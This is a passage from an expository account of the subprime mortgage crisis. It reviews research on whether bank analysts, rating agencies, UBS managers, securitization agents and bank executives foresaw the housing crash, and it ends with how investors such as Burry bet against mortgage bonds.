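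The economists first asked whether anyone could have estimated in time how sensitive foreclosures were to house prices. They built standard default models from Massachusetts property records that ended in 2004, then fed in the house prices that actually followed. A model based on purchases from 2000 to 2004 predicted about 85 percent of the foreclosures by the end of 2007 among subprime borrowers who bought in 2004, and 63 percent among those who bought in 2005. A model that used data back to 1990, and so included a regional slump in prices, predicted only a third of the foreclosures among the 2005 buyers. An analyst who knew future house prices would therefore have forecast a steep rise in foreclosures, though smaller than the one that occurred, but an analyst who wanted a reassuring forecast could have found a respectable model to support it.

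The data most of the industry used were also flawed because they tracked loans instead of owners. If a family refinanced twice and then defaulted, the loan data showed two repaid loans and one default, while the property records showed one family that lost its house.

The economists then read what analysts at JPMorgan, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, UBS and Lehman had written from 2004 to 2006. The economists mostly did not reveal which bank had written what. In April 2006, analysts at one of the banks reported that 20 percent of loans were delinquent in Greeley, Colorado, where house prices had risen 6 percent since the loans were made, but only 2 percent were delinquent in Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen 88 percent. The Bakersfield loans looked excellent even though the appraiser Gary Crabtree was reporting a very large fraud ring there at about the same time. If the bank's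 analysts had extended their estimates to a 20 percent fall in prices, they would have predicted a delinquency rate of 35 percent. The actual rate on a comparable group of loans in 2008 was 39 percent.

Standard & Poor's was the exception, because it badly underestimated the damage a crash would do. In September 2005 its analysts tested their ratings against a two-year fall in house prices of 30 percent for half of a mortgage pool and 10 percent for the other half, which was close to what happened. They predicted losses of 5.8 percent and no harm to any bond rated BBB or better. Lehman's analysts expected about the same loss with prices rising 5 percent a year. In December analysts at another bank objected that Standard & Poor's loss figure was less than half their own for the same scenario.

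The banks' analysts understood what a crash in house prices would do, but they did not expect one. Those who had criticized Standard & Poor's wrote in the same report that the risk of a national decline in prices "appears remote." They pointed out that prices had not fallen over a full year since at least 1972, that regional declines had come with deep regional recessions, and that few economists expected a recession soon. An analyst at a different bank thought prices would "rust but not bust." Others replied that prices had held up only in nominal terms and had fallen many times after adjusting for inflation.

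This optimism lasted well beyond the peak. JPMorgan's analysts titled their February 2007 update on house prices "Tentative stabilization in HPA" (house price appreciation). In September they thought prices were near the bottom, but the title of the November update began with "UGLY!"

Some analysts came close to describing the full problem. In the fall of 2005, analysts at one bank wrote that AAA-rated mortgage bonds were unlikely to default but that a downgrade alone "may be disastrous" for investors who had to value their holdings at market prices. That is roughly what happened in the summer of 2007. But the warning was a brief remark in a report about other things, and Gerardi and colleagues found no report from 2005 or 2006 that described the full problem.

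All five banks sold mortgage bonds, and their analysts were writing for customers, so their published optimism may not reflect what they privately thought. The Lehman analysts also did little to draw attention to the meltdown scenario in their own table. But people who wanted to conceal a danger would be unlikely to print an accurate estimate of its size.

### Whether 5 percent was reasonable

Economists could not agree on house prices either. Jonathan McCarthy and Richard Peach argued in 2004 that prices were reasonable, as did Charles Himmelberg, Christopher Mayer and Todd Sinai in 2005. The pessimists included Joshua Gallin and Andreas Lehnert. Lehnert also co-wrote the study of the banks' reports with three others, and they concluded that at the start of 2005 a person could genuinely believe that prices would not fall much.

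When experts disagree about whether prices are too high, a careful forecaster should consider a wide range of outcomes, but Lehman's analysts put most of the probability on rising prices. They gave a 30 percent probability to growth of 8 or 11 percent a year for the life of the loans, and only 20 percent to three years of flat or falling prices. The probability-weighted average of their scenarios was growth of about 5 percent a year over the first three years. Robert Shiller had calculated that house prices rose by less than 1 percent a year after inflation from 1890 to 2004. With inflation near 3 percent, Lehman's forecast was about 2 percent a year after inflation, faster than the long-run average even though prices were already at a record.

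Löffler (2008), in *Caught in the Housing Crash*, took another approach. Löffler, a finance professor at the University of Ulm in Germany, asked what a bank's risk managers would have found if they had ignored the debate and applied a textbook model to past prices. The model is one equation:

*y*ₜ = *a* + *ρy*ₜ₋₁ + *ε*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the percentage change in house prices in a quarter, *a* is a constant, *ρ* is the share of the previous quarter's change that carries over, and *ε*ₜ is a random shock. Löffler estimated the equation with data up to June 2005, simulated 100,000 possible futures and looked at the worst ones.

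Löffler's first attempt used the Case-Shiller national index, which starts in 1987, and the result was reassuring. The estimated *ρ* was 0.92, which means that about 70 percent of an unusual price rise persists a year later, so the model mostly extended the boom. Even the worst one-in-a-thousand scenario showed little more than a flattening of prices, with small declines after three years.

Löffler then used a government index that starts in 1975 and adjusted it for inflation. This gave a *ρ* of 0.53, meaning that only about 8 percent of an unusual rise lasts a year, and the worst-case forecasts were much lower. The 1 percent worst case for the third quarter of 2008 was 2 percent below the level that prices actually reached. The statistical model that best fitted the old data gave a worst case 14 percent below that level. Banks say they prepare for losses with a yearly probability of 0.1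 percent or less, so by their own standards they should have been ready for a worse fall than the index showed by 2008.

Fannie Mae's published stress test was far milder. It assumed that house prices would drop 5 percent at once and then return to their long-run path. After three years, prices in the test were higher than in the 3 percent worst case from Löffler's model. Fannie Mae wanted enough capital for an AA rating, but Löffler estimated that a test this mild justified only BB+, a speculative grade.

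One weakness of the result is that it depends on the choice of index, which Löffler made in December 2008, when everybody knew what had happened. Löffler argues that a routine statistical test could not rule out unlimited growth in the shorter series, and that this should have led a careful risk manager to look for a longer one. The model's test was also fairly easy, because the longer index recorded a gentler crash and the comparison ends before prices stopped falling. The largest quarterly drop on that index up to the fall of 2008 was 3.3 percent after inflation, compared with 6.9 percent on the Case-Shiller index.

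The exercise also doesn't show that Lehman's 5 percent was too low. In Löffler's simulations, prices fell as low as they actually did somewhat more than 1 percent of the time. By that standard, Mago and Shu were not complacent. Löffler's evidence counts more heavily against the people who decided how much risk a bank could carry. A forecaster can be right to call a 5 percent event unlikely, but a bank with a 5 percent chance of going bankrupt doesn't deserve a high credit rating.

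### Tom Zimmerman's rule

Tom Zimmerman, a mortgage analyst at the Swiss bank UBS, found a way to forecast losses without forecasting house prices. He knew how much prices mattered, and in September 2005 he subtitled a presentation on subprime bonds "Its (Almost) All About Home Prices." The fullest account of his method is stories.finance's *The 2007-08 Subprime Mortgage Meltdown, Personally*, a memoir by his colleague Douglas Lucas. Lucas is not a neutral source, because he analyzed CDOs at UBS, based his own forecasts on Zimmerman's and credits Zimmerman with his success.

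Zimmerman added a pool's existing defaults to those he expected from borrowers who were behind on their payments, then multiplied the sum by a factor that depended on the pool's age. The factor for a one-year-old pool was five, because lifetime defaults had historically been about five times the first-year figure.

Suppose two pools of $100 million are each a year old and their paperwork looks the same. In the first, $1 million of loans has defaulted and Zimmerman expects another $1 million from borrowers in arrears, so he forecasts lifetime defaults of $10 million. In the second, both figures are $3 million and he forecasts $30 million. If lenders recover half of what borrowers owe, the first pool loses 5 percent and the second 15 percent. If both pools are divided into tranches as in the earlier example, the first pool's middle tranche loses nothing and the second's loses two-thirds of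 its value.

In 2008 UBS hired about six statisticians and physicists to do better. They rented a supercomputer and built a model from everything lenders had recorded about borrowers, such as income, debts and credit scores. But false statements about income and occupancy were most common on the loans that defaulted, so the model classified some of the riskiest borrowers as well-paid owner-occupiers. Zimmerman's rule relied on whether borrowers had paid, which is much harder to falsify.

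His rule also worked better for new kinds of loans. Older data could show how often borrowers with low credit scores or small down payments defaulted. But many recent loans combined several of these weaknesses, and the physicists had no way to tell whether the risks added up or multiplied. A pool's early defaults already reflected their combined effect. According to the stories.finance memoir, Zimmerman's predictions were much more accurate, though Lucas gives no figures for the rival model.

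The rule also had limits. Zimmerman had to adjust it when lenders stopped making subprime loans and borrowers could no longer refinance, and he roughly doubled his loss estimates during 2008. Like any method based on missed payments, it detected trouble late. An investor could use it to help decide which bonds to sell, but a lender could not have used it in 2005 to predict that prices were about to turn. Lucas says, however, that Zimmerman had been raising alarms about loan quality since 2005.

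In February 2007 Zimmerman named six low-rated subprime bonds that he expected to default, and Chris Flanagan of JPMorgan named 11. Flanagan also co-wrote JPMorgan's updates on the "stabilization" of house prices, so an analyst could evidently expect particular bonds to fail and still think the market was steadying. By April 2008 Zimmerman's list included 35 bonds still rated AAA.

Rating agencies were far more optimistic than Zimmerman. In late 2007 Moody's expected losses of 11 percent on subprime loans made in 2006. Its stress case, the losses a bond insurer had to be able to survive to be rated AAA, was 19 percent. Zimmerman's ordinary forecast for the same loans was 19.7 percent.

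Even he was too optimistic. In December 2007 Lucas used Zimmerman's numbers to predict an average loss of 43 percent on the senior tranches of 208 CDOs. The hedge fund manager John Paulson told Lucas this was absurdly low, and economists at the Philadelphia Fed later put the figure at 67 to 76 percent.

### How UBS received the warnings

Zimmerman and Lucas published their forecasts in UBS's research reports, which both customers and colleagues could read. They met resistance inside the bank. In November 2007 Lucas told investors that the bond insurer Ambac would lose $3.75 billion on the CDOs it had guaranteed. This upset UBS's municipal bond department, which held bonds that Ambac insured. When the department called Laurie Goodman, who ran the research group, she said there was nothing to discuss. Ambac announced a $3.5 billion write-down two months later. Lucas writes that by 2008 senior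 managers no longer trusted their own risk department's optimistic estimates but would not accept Zimmerman's either.

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) supports part of this explanation. The commission, which supervised UBS, investigated the period before August 2007 and confirmed the conclusions of the bank's own inquiry. It found that UBS's mortgage researchers had published a lot of information pointing to a worsening subprime market. They had also given investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" The bank's managers did not respond to these signals.

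But the commission also found that the researchers had not expected AAA-rated securities to suffer losses and had given no warning about them before the crisis. Zimmerman's list of doomed AAA bonds came later. This mattered because the largest single source of UBS's losses was about $50 billion in the most senior CDO tranches, all rated AAA. Managers who followed every published warning from their own analysts might have sold the BBB bonds and kept the AAA tranches that caused the largest losses.

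UBS was still buying more of these tranches in the second quarter of 2007. In May the managers of its bond business were planning for considerable growth in securitization and thought they would need higher risk limits. The commission found no evidence that risk controllers had recognized the danger and ignored it. It had reasons to be lenient, since it relied partly on the bank's own inquiry and admitted that supervisors had missed the risks too. Still, the purchases would be hard to explain if UBS's managers had known what the tranches were worth.

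The findings also bear on Löffler's question of whether models or managers failed. UBS based its stress tests on historical statistics and rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic, so someone at the bank had considered a more severe shock before it decided not to plan for one.

### Separate experts for bonds and CDOs

The analysts who studied subprime loans and those who judged CDOs usually worked in different departments and worried about different things. In *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (2011), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie traces this division using documents and 87 interviews, mostly with people from the industry. He argues that the division helps explain why so few saw the danger in CDOs built from mortgage bonds.

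Mortgage specialists had traditionally worried about borrowers who repaid too early. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guaranteed most of the older bonds against default, so an investor's main risk was that homeowners would refinance when interest rates fell, leaving the investor to reinvest the money at lower rates. By that standard, subprime loans looked attractive. Subprime borrowers refinanced often, but usually because of changes in their own lives, so their repayments depended less on interest rates. Investors paid extra for loans without proof of income because those borrowers repaid more slowly.

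CDO specialists had started out with corporate loans and bonds. They worried mainly about default and correlation, the tendency of borrowers to default together. All three big rating agencies kept CDO and mortgage specialists in separate groups. When banks began to build CDOs from mortgage bonds, the mortgage group rated the bonds, and the CDO group took those ratings as given and analyzed the new securities much like any other CDO.

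The second step depended heavily on the number chosen for correlation. In November 2001, Standard & Poor's released a rating program that set the correlation at 0.3 for companies in the same industry and at zero for companies in different industries. The agency had few past defaults to estimate these correlations from. It chose 0.3 partly because the results matched those of its older, cruder method, which lowered the ratings of companies in any industry that made up more than 8 percent of a pool.

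The earlier example of two bonds, each with a 10 percent chance of default, shows how much the correlation matters. The agencies used a type of model called a Gaussian copula. In that model, the chance that both bonds default and the senior tranche fails is 2.2 percent at a correlation of 0.3 and 6.9 percent at 0.9, about three times as high. Mortgage pools were so alike that a high correlation would have suited them better than one chosen for companies in the same industry. MacKenzie calls the choice of 0.3 pivotal to what followed.

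CDOs also displaced the investors who had been most likely to notice a bad pool. Before the CDO boom, the buyers of BBB tranches often had their own models of default. As late as 2001 to 2003, they might take a week to study the individual loan records, and they could demand a different pool if they disliked what they found. Banks often sold these tranches first, because they could always sell the AAA tranches afterwards "to people who don't want to think," as one of MacKenzie's interviewees put it. Once CDOs were buying the BBB tranches, banks no longer needed those investors' approval.

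This helps explain how Lehman's table and the AAA ratings could coexist. To see the conflict, someone had to run the mortgage specialists' loss forecast through a model of a CDO. Software for this was available, but under the rating agencies' own procedure, the mortgage group gave the CDO group only a letter grade. The CDO group could not tell from a BBB rating that the bond would probably become worthless if house prices stayed flat for three years, or that hundreds of other BBB bonds would become worthless at the same time.

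Neil Fligstein, Jonah Stuart Brundage and Michael Schultz describe a similar blind spot among policymakers in *Seeing Like the Fed* (2017), a study of transcripts from the Federal Reserve's interest rate committee. They argue that the committee's members understood the economy mainly through macroeconomic theory, which made it hard for them to connect foreclosures with mortgage-backed securities and the danger to the wider economy. Members also tended to interpret troubling facts optimistically. Mortgage experts would not necessarily have done better in their place, since many of those experts expected prices to stabilize.

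UBS's research group knew that loans from 2006 were especially bad, but the bank's risk managers could not readily look up which years' loans lay behind its securities. Their reports also left out positions that UBS had hedged, even where the hedge covered only the first 2 to 4 percent of losses. On a $1 billion holding, such a hedge pays at most $40 million, yet the reports left out the full $1 billion. In its account to shareholders, as summarized in AFP's *UBS explains huge subprime losses* (2008), UBS faulted its risk controllers for not sufficiently "challenging" the CDO desk as the desk's holdings grew.

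UBS's internal auditors identified the central problem before August 2007, while examining losses at the bank's in-house investment fund, Dillon Read Capital Management. They told a risk committee that an AAA-rated CDO tranche could lose its protection much more suddenly than other AAA-rated debt. The committee ordered a detailed review of the investment bank's positions to find out whether it faced the same risk. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

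## What insiders did with their own money

UBS's records show what its managers wrote and approved, but not what they privately believed. People in the mortgage business had reasons to hide any doubts. A trader who doubted the bonds still earned a bonus for selling them, and after the crash, anyone facing a lawsuit had a reason to insist that nobody could have predicted it.

Economists have looked at what insiders did with their own money. Suppose a trader buys an $800,000 second home in 2005. A 30 percent fall in its price would cost the trader $240,000, and no bonus depends on the purchase, so a trader who thought such a fall likely would probably wait. Buying the home therefore suggests that the trader doesn't expect one, but the trader may also want the house enough to accept a loss, have just received a large bonus, or have made an offsetting bet elsewhere. Share sales are ambiguous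 too, because an executive with a fortune in one company's stock has good reason to sell some of it even when the company's prospects are excellent.

The two kinds of evidence seem to conflict. Home purchases suggest that people in the business did not expect house prices to fall, while share sales suggest that some bank executives knew their own banks were taking dangerous risks.

### The homes of 400 managers

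Cheng and colleagues tested whether people who worked in mortgage securities knew during the boom that a large housing crisis was likely to come soon. They drew names from the 1,760 on the 2006 conference list until they had public records on 400 securitization agents, and they included extra people from firms at the center of the crisis. Most of the 400 were vice presidents, senior vice presidents or managing directors.

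They compared the agents with 400 stock analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders. The analysts worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, but had no special knowledge of housing. A second comparison group represented the wealthy public and consisted of 400 lawyers of similar age who worked in the same places and did not specialize in real estate.

If the agents knew a crash was coming, they should have sold homes before it, or at least avoided buying more. They should also have done better on their home trades than the other groups, and spent cautiously relative to their incomes, which were about to fall.

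| | Securitization agents | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced, per 100 homeowners, 2004 to 2006 | 9.4 | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| Second homes bought and moves to a more expensive home, per 100 homeowners, 2004 to 2006 | 29.1 | 21.6 | 19.8 |
| Effect of trading on returns, 2000 to 2010 | −3.8 points | −2.0 points | −2.0 points |
| Average price of a home bought in 2004 to 2006, as a multiple of income | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

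The top two rows add up the rates for the three years. The agents sold less often than either comparison group, but the differences are small and could be mostly chance. Moving is expensive, so people who expected prices to fall might still have kept their homes. But nobody had to buy a second home, and in 2005 the agents bought a second home or a more expensive one at a rate of 12.1 per 100 homeowners, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. After adjusting for age and for owning several homes already, Cheng and colleagues put the gap with the analysts at 6.8 per 100, which is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the gap with the lawyers could be.

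The agents were no more careful where the boom was most extreme. In 2004 and 2005, they made 22 more purchases a year per 100 homeowners than the analysts did in Southern California, and 5.5 more in the New York area, where prices had risen less. The California comparison covers only 52 people, but the result is the opposite of what one would expect from the popular story.

The economists measured trading results with a hypothetical portfolio for each person, made up of the homes he or she owned in early 2000 and enough cash to pay for every later purchase. They then compared its return with what the person would have earned by never trading again. Trading lowered returns for all three groups. After adjusting for age, the economists found that it lowered the agents' returns by 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts', or about $29,000 on the average agent's starting portfolio of $1.08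 million.

The 161 agents on the selling side lost 6 points more by trading homes than the 239 who worked for investors, which doesn't fit the popular story that only the sellers knew the bonds were bad. Agents at the firms whose shares did worst in the crisis, such as Lehman and Countrywide, also did worse with their homes than agents at the firms that came through best.

The agents also did not spend as if they expected their high incomes to end soon. The average income on their mortgage applications was $92,000 higher in 2004 to 2006 than in the previous four years, a rise of 37 percent. Someone who expected the mortgage business to collapse would have treated the increase as temporary and bought a cheaper home relative to income. The agents' average ratio of home price to income rose from 3.2 to 3.4, and the other two groups' ratios rose by similar amounts.

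### Other explanations for the purchases

The agents got larger raises than the analysts, whose incomes rose by only 16 percent, and this could explain some of the agents' buying. When Cheng and colleagues compared agents and analysts at the same 19 firms, the agents still bought more in 2002 and 2003 and again in 2006 and 2007. But in 2004 and 2005 the gap was only 2.5 per 100 and could be due to chance. So there is stronger evidence that the agents were not cautious than that they were unusually bold.

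The typical agent borrowed about 80 percent of a home's price throughout the period, much like the other groups. An agent who expected a crash might instead have borrowed almost the whole price and planned to leave the loss to the lender. The agents also showed no preference for states where lenders cannot easily pursue a defaulting borrower's other assets.

In 2007 and 2008 the agents sold homes somewhat more often than the analysts. The difference came mainly from agents who had lost their jobs, so it is not strong evidence of good timing. Many of them were selling homes they had bought only a few years earlier, which suggests that they had expected their high incomes to last.

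Cheng and colleagues could not see the agents' other finances, so some agents may have offset the risk of owning a home by betting against homebuilders' shares. The economists think this was difficult, since such bets are costly and the shares follow house prices only loosely. A more serious limitation is that the agents were not subprime borrowers. Their purchases reflect what they expected to happen to prices where they bought. An agent could know that a pool of subprime loans was bad and still expect a condominium in New York to hold its value.

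Someone who bought a home may still have thought a crash was possible. A person who believed every number in Lehman's 2005 table, including the 5 percent chance of a meltdown, could sensibly have bought a second home. The purchases are good evidence against the claim that people in the business expected a crash, but they don't show whether those people knew how bad one would be.

### A missing group of lawyers

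In an April 2012 draft of the study, Cheng and colleagues also studied real estate lawyers, who knew housing well but had no direct stake in the deals they worked on. The lawyers bought fewer homes than the agents, in some cases sold more, and had significantly better results from 2004 to 2010. They also did better than other lawyers. The economists concluded that the crash could have been foreseen, and that the agents may have been too close to the market to judge it well.

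The real estate lawyers do not appear in the main text of the 2014 article. The economists also changed their conclusion, allowing that even a rational analysis of everything the agents knew might not have revealed the bubble. The draft found no significant difference in trading results between the agents and the two main comparison groups, while the article reports that the agents did worse than the analysts. Both versions found that the agents were no more cautious than people without their knowledge, so that result deserves the most weight. The lawyers would be valuable evidence that careful outsiders could see the danger, but a result missing from the published comparison is weak support for that claim.

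### Bank executives' share sales

An executive can sell shares more easily than a home, and US law requires senior executives to report their trades. *Anticipating the Financial Crisis* (Peydró, Akin and Marin, 2016) used these reports to study 170 American banks. At each bank, at least one of the top five executives (the chairman, the chief executive, the president and the heads of finance and operations) sold shares between January 2005 and March 2006, just before house prices peaked.

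For each bank they added up the top executives' sales over those 15 months as a percentage of the bank's market value, then subtracted the sales in 2004. They related this figure to the bank's later stock return with the equation

*R* = *a* + *bS* + *e*

Here *R* is the bank's yearly return from July 2007 to December 2008, *S* is the extra selling, *a* and *b* are constants to estimate, and *e* is everything else that affected the return. The estimate of *b* is −0.163, which means that one standard deviation more extra selling went with a return 7.33 percentage points lower. One standard deviation is 0.45 percent of a bank's value, or about $1.9 million at the median bank. The average bank in the sample lost 28 percent a year.

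The relationship was stronger at banks with an above-median share of their assets in real estate loans, where returns were 13.33 points lower for each standard deviation of extra selling. It was not significant at the other banks. Sales by independent directors and by officers below the top five did not predict returns. Peydró and colleagues conclude that the top executives understood the risks their banks were taking and were not merely too optimistic. The main result held when they controlled for the bank's size, debt and earlier stock returns, and it became slightly stronger when they left out sales of shares acquired by exercising options.

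The average bank's top executives sold 0.29 percent of its value in the 15 months, or about 0.019 percent a month, compared with about 0.021 percent a month in 2004. The result therefore does not mean that bank executives as a group rushed to sell before the peak. The measure of extra selling subtracts 12 months of sales from 15, so an executive who sold at a constant pace would appear to have sold more. The study compares banks by how heavily their executives sold, and those differences explain less than 5 percent of the variation in returns.

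The differences between groups are also less certain than they look. With the control variables included, the estimate of *b* is −0.224 for banks with a lot of real estate lending and −0.090 for the others. The gap is only about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Officers below the top five sold so little stock that the estimate for them is imprecise, and their sales could have been as informative per dollar as those of the top five.

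Most of these banks were also much smaller than the big Wall Street firms. The median bank had $2.2 billion in assets, and the measure of exposure counts ordinary loans backed by real estate, not the CDO tranches that caused heavy losses at Citigroup and UBS. An executive at such a bank could have learned that its borrowers were weak without knowing anything about mortgage securities.

If top executives knew their banks were in danger, they might also have made the banks safer. Peydró and colleagues found that banks whose executives sold heavily did not reduce their debt, dividends or real estate lending any more than other banks did. They suggest this was because loans take time to be repaid, cutting a dividend alarms investors, and no manager wants to pull back while competitors are still growing. But the executives may also have made no extra cuts because they weren't worried.

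### Chief executives' losses and earlier gains

Many bank chief executives kept most of their shares and lost large sums. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) studied 95 mostly large banks and found that the median chief executive held stock and options worth $35.6 million at the end of 2006, more than eight times that year's pay. Companies that set a minimum typically require their chief executive to own shares worth three to five times base salary. The median chief executive in the study owned shares worth more than 25 times base salary, so most of the holdings were voluntary.

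Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that bank chief executives sold off their shares in 2007 or 2008. Banks whose chief executives had the most to gain from a higher share price did worse in the crisis, with returns 9.6 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in this incentive. The economists conclude that chief executives took risks they thought were good for shareholders and did not expect them to turn out badly.

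The two largest stakes belonged to James Cayne of Bear Stearns and Richard Fuld of Lehman. In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) calculate that Cayne's shares were worth $963 million at their peak in January 2007, and that he received $61 million for them after the bank's rescue. Fuld's shares were worth $931 million at their peak in February 2007 and became almost worthless. He sold nearly 3 million of them for about $600,000 on the day Lehman filed for bankruptcy.

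Journalists and other commentators used these losses to argue that pay could not have encouraged recklessness. Bebchuk and colleagues object that this leaves out the money the executives had already taken home. From 2000 to 2008, the top five executives at Bear Stearns collected about $1.4 billion from cash bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman collected about $1 billion. Both teams took out far more than their holdings were worth at the start of the period, and they did not have to return any bonuses.

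These totals don't settle whether the executives saw the crash coming. Their sales year by year are more revealing.

| Year | Bear Stearns, top five | Of which Cayne | Lehman, top five | Of which Fuld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $318 million | $67 million | $93 million | $53 million |
| 2004 | $162 million | $32 million | $83 million | $20 million |
| 2005 | $131 million | $25 million | $170 million | $99 million |
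| 2006 | $46 million | $12 million | $167 million | $109 million |
| 2007 | $48 million | $15 million | $116 million | $54 million |

The figures are net proceeds in January 2009 dollars. Bear Stearns executives sold less each year as the housing peak approached, the opposite of what people expecting a collapse would do. At Lehman, Fuld's sales rose fivefold between 2004 and 2006, which looks much more suspicious, but part of the increase may be due to when he could sell his stock awards. Lehman's executives had to wait five years to sell them, and the awards for 2000 became available in November 2005. Fuld also kept 10.8 million shares.

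Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives, who would otherwise have sold everything, did not foresee the collapse. But they argue that executives could still have had an incentive to take the risk. If a risky strategy brings an executive an extra $20 million in cash each year but has a 10 percent chance each year of wiping out a $100 million stake, the expected loss is only $10 million a year. The strategy is worth it to the executive, who does not need to know when the bank will fail or even think failure likely. Bhagat and Bolton (2011), in *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, call this the managerial incentives hypothesis. They contrast it with the view of Fahlenbrach and Stulz, who agree that the chief executives did not see the collapse coming but think pay was not to blame.

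Peydró and colleagues reply that Fahlenbrach and Stulz looked for sales in the wrong months. They rely on a theory, which Marin helped develop, that insiders sell well before a crash and then stop, because sales just before bad news invite prosecution. In their own data, sales from early 2005 to March 2006 predicted returns in the crisis, but sales over the following 15 months did not. The two studies are therefore compatible, but the lack of late sales can't show whether executives foresaw the crash, since those who suspected nothing would also have had no reason to sell.

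Other research disagrees about the timing. Cziraki (2018), in *Trading by bank insiders before and during the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, found that insiders' trades during 2006 predicted their banks' returns in the crisis, and that insiders at banks with high exposure to housing began to trade differently from those at banks with low exposure in mid-2006. In Cziraki's 2011 draft, insiders at the highly exposed banks sold 30 percent more stock than those at the others. According to Peydró and colleagues, an intermediate version of Cziraki's study found no such link for trades in 2005, when their own signal begins. They attribute the difference to their larger sample, focus on the top five executives, and method. Both studies suggest that insiders' trades contained some information about which banks would do badly, but if the signal moves by a year when the sample changes, it is hard to say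 what the insiders knew or when they learned it.

### Reconciling homes and shares

Seniority is one possible explanation. Top executives made the share sales that predicted trouble, while the agents who bought second homes were midlevel managers. Top executives see a whole bank's accounts and might notice dangers that a bond trader would miss. But Cheng and colleagues chose midlevel managers because they were closer to the mortgages, and at UBS, senior managers did not respond to the warnings their researchers published. Cayne and Fuld were as senior as anyone on Wall Street and kept enormous stakes in their firms. Seniority may have helped executives judge their own banks, but there is little sign that it helped anyone predict house prices.

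Diversification must account for much of the selling. The top teams at Bear Stearns and Lehman took money out every year from 2000, long before the housing boom ended. Diversification could even explain some of the pattern that Peydró and colleagues found, because they measure sales as a share of the bank's value rather than of the executive's own stake. An executive who owns 5 percent of a bank and sells a tenth of that stake counts as a heavier seller than one who owns 0.1 percent and sells all of it. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks whose executives held large stakes did worse. If those executives also routinely sold more, heavy selling would predict poor returns even if nobody had foreseen anything. Peydró and colleagues' result held when they controlled for executives' pay at 44 of the banks, but a year's pay is not the same as a stake built up over a career.

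The most convincing explanation is that selling a bank's shares and staying out of the housing market depend on different beliefs. An executive needs to believe only that the bank is riskier than its share price implies to sell, while a buyer who stays out of the market has to expect local house prices to fall within the next few years. An executive whose bank had lent too much to weak borrowers could therefore have sold some stock in 2005 and used the proceeds to buy a beach house.

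The averages may also hide a few agents who saw the collapse coming. In 2005 the analysts made 7.0 purchases per 100 homeowners, and the margin of error on the gap between them and the agents was about 4.6. If the agents had otherwise behaved like the analysts, about two-thirds of them would have had to stop buying before the study could detect their caution with confidence. Twenty well-informed people among the 400 would not have noticeably changed the purchase rate.

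Insiders who doubted the housing market would have been easier to spot if they had sold their homes. In 2005, the agents sold homes without replacing them at a rate of 2.4 per 100, so the rate would have roughly tripled if another five in every hundred had sold without buying again. The study therefore makes a wave of selling unlikely, but it could have missed a small group who rented out a spare condominium and bought nothing more. The sample would also miss anyone whose doubts had led them to leave the business by early 2006.

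An insider who pulls money out of an investment may still not be certain it will fail. Ralph Cioffi and Matthew Tannin managed the two Bear Stearns hedge funds that collapsed in the summer of 2007, and both had their own money in the funds. In 2008 federal prosecutors charged them with misleading investors about the funds' condition. They also accused Cioffi of insider trading for moving $2 million of his roughly $6 million out in March 2007. Cioffi left the rest in the funds. A jury acquitted both men in November 2009.

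## Who bet against mortgages and what the bet required

Investors could avoid losses by selling their houses or bank shares before the crash, but to profit from it they had to bet against mortgage bonds, which was almost impossible until 2005. The usual way to bet against a security is to borrow it, sell it and buy it back later for less, but the riskier tranches of mortgage bonds were so small and hard to find that nobody could borrow them. Investors could bet against homebuilders' shares instead, but this was risky because the shares could keep rising for years. Credit default swaps made it possible to bet against the bonds directly, because the buyer of a swap did not need to own or borrow the bond.

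### The price of protection

In September 2006 Greg Lippmann, the head of CDO trading at Deutsche Bank, told a hedge fund that he would accept an order at "260" on a bond backed by loans from the subprime lender Fremont, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the Senate subcommittee's report. Traders quote premiums in hundredths of a percentage point, so protection cost 2.6 percent a year, or $7.8 million for three years on $100 million of bonds. If we ignore interest and assume the bonds lose either everything or nothing, the buyer breaks even when the chance of a total loss is 7.8 percent.

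| Chance of a total loss | Expected payout | Expected profit after premiums | Chance of losing the whole $7.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $5 million | −$2.8 million | 95 percent |
| 7.8 percent | $7.8 million | zero | 92.2 percent |
| 20 percent | $20 million | $12.2 million | 80 percent |
| 50 percent | $50 million | $42.2 million | 50 percent |

Lehman's analysts, who expected house prices to keep rising, had estimated a 20 percent chance of losses big enough to wipe out a typical BBB bond. If the Fremont bond was typical, protection on it was cheap even by Lehman's numbers. The losses might have taken more than three years to arrive, but five years of premiums would have cost only $13 million. In 2005 Lippmann had estimated that a bet against BBB bonds could pay eight times its cost. Such a bet would break even if the chance of a payout was about one in eight, so an investor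 could find it attractive without thinking a crash likely.

But a buyer who believed the 20 percent figure would also have expected to lose the entire premium four times out of five, and might have run out of money before learning whether the bonds would fail. Suppose a fund with $20 million from its investors buys protection on $100 million of bonds. After a year it has paid $2.6 million, and the market premium has fallen to 1.6 percent. A new buyer would pay $3.2 million for the remaining two years of protection, while the fund still owes $5.2 million. The fund has therefore lost another $2 million on paper, which leaves it down 23 percent. If its investors demand their money back, it has to close the contract at that price. If the bonds then fail in the third year, the fund will miss a payout worth five times the money it started with.

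### Burry, Paulson and Eisman

Michael Burry, who watched the mortgage industry from just outside it, had trained as a doctor and ran a hedge fund called Scion Capital. In *Missteps to Mayhem*, a lecture at Vanderbilt University, Burry (2011) said he had taught himself from the filings that issuers of mortgage securities had to make. He was looking for the moment when lenders could not make credit any easier, because he thought house prices would peak then.

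By the summer of 2005, loans that initially required only interest payments often made up more than 40 percent of a subprime pool, compared with 10 percent a year earlier. Lenders were also promoting loans that let borrowers pay almost nothing each month and added the unpaid interest to the debt. Burry reasoned that such loans made sense only if everybody expected house prices to rise. He expected lenders to withdraw them as soon as prices stalled, and prices to then fall steeply for lack of credit. He also expected borrowers to default when their low opening rates expired, but later evidence on monthly payments suggests the expiring rates mattered much less.

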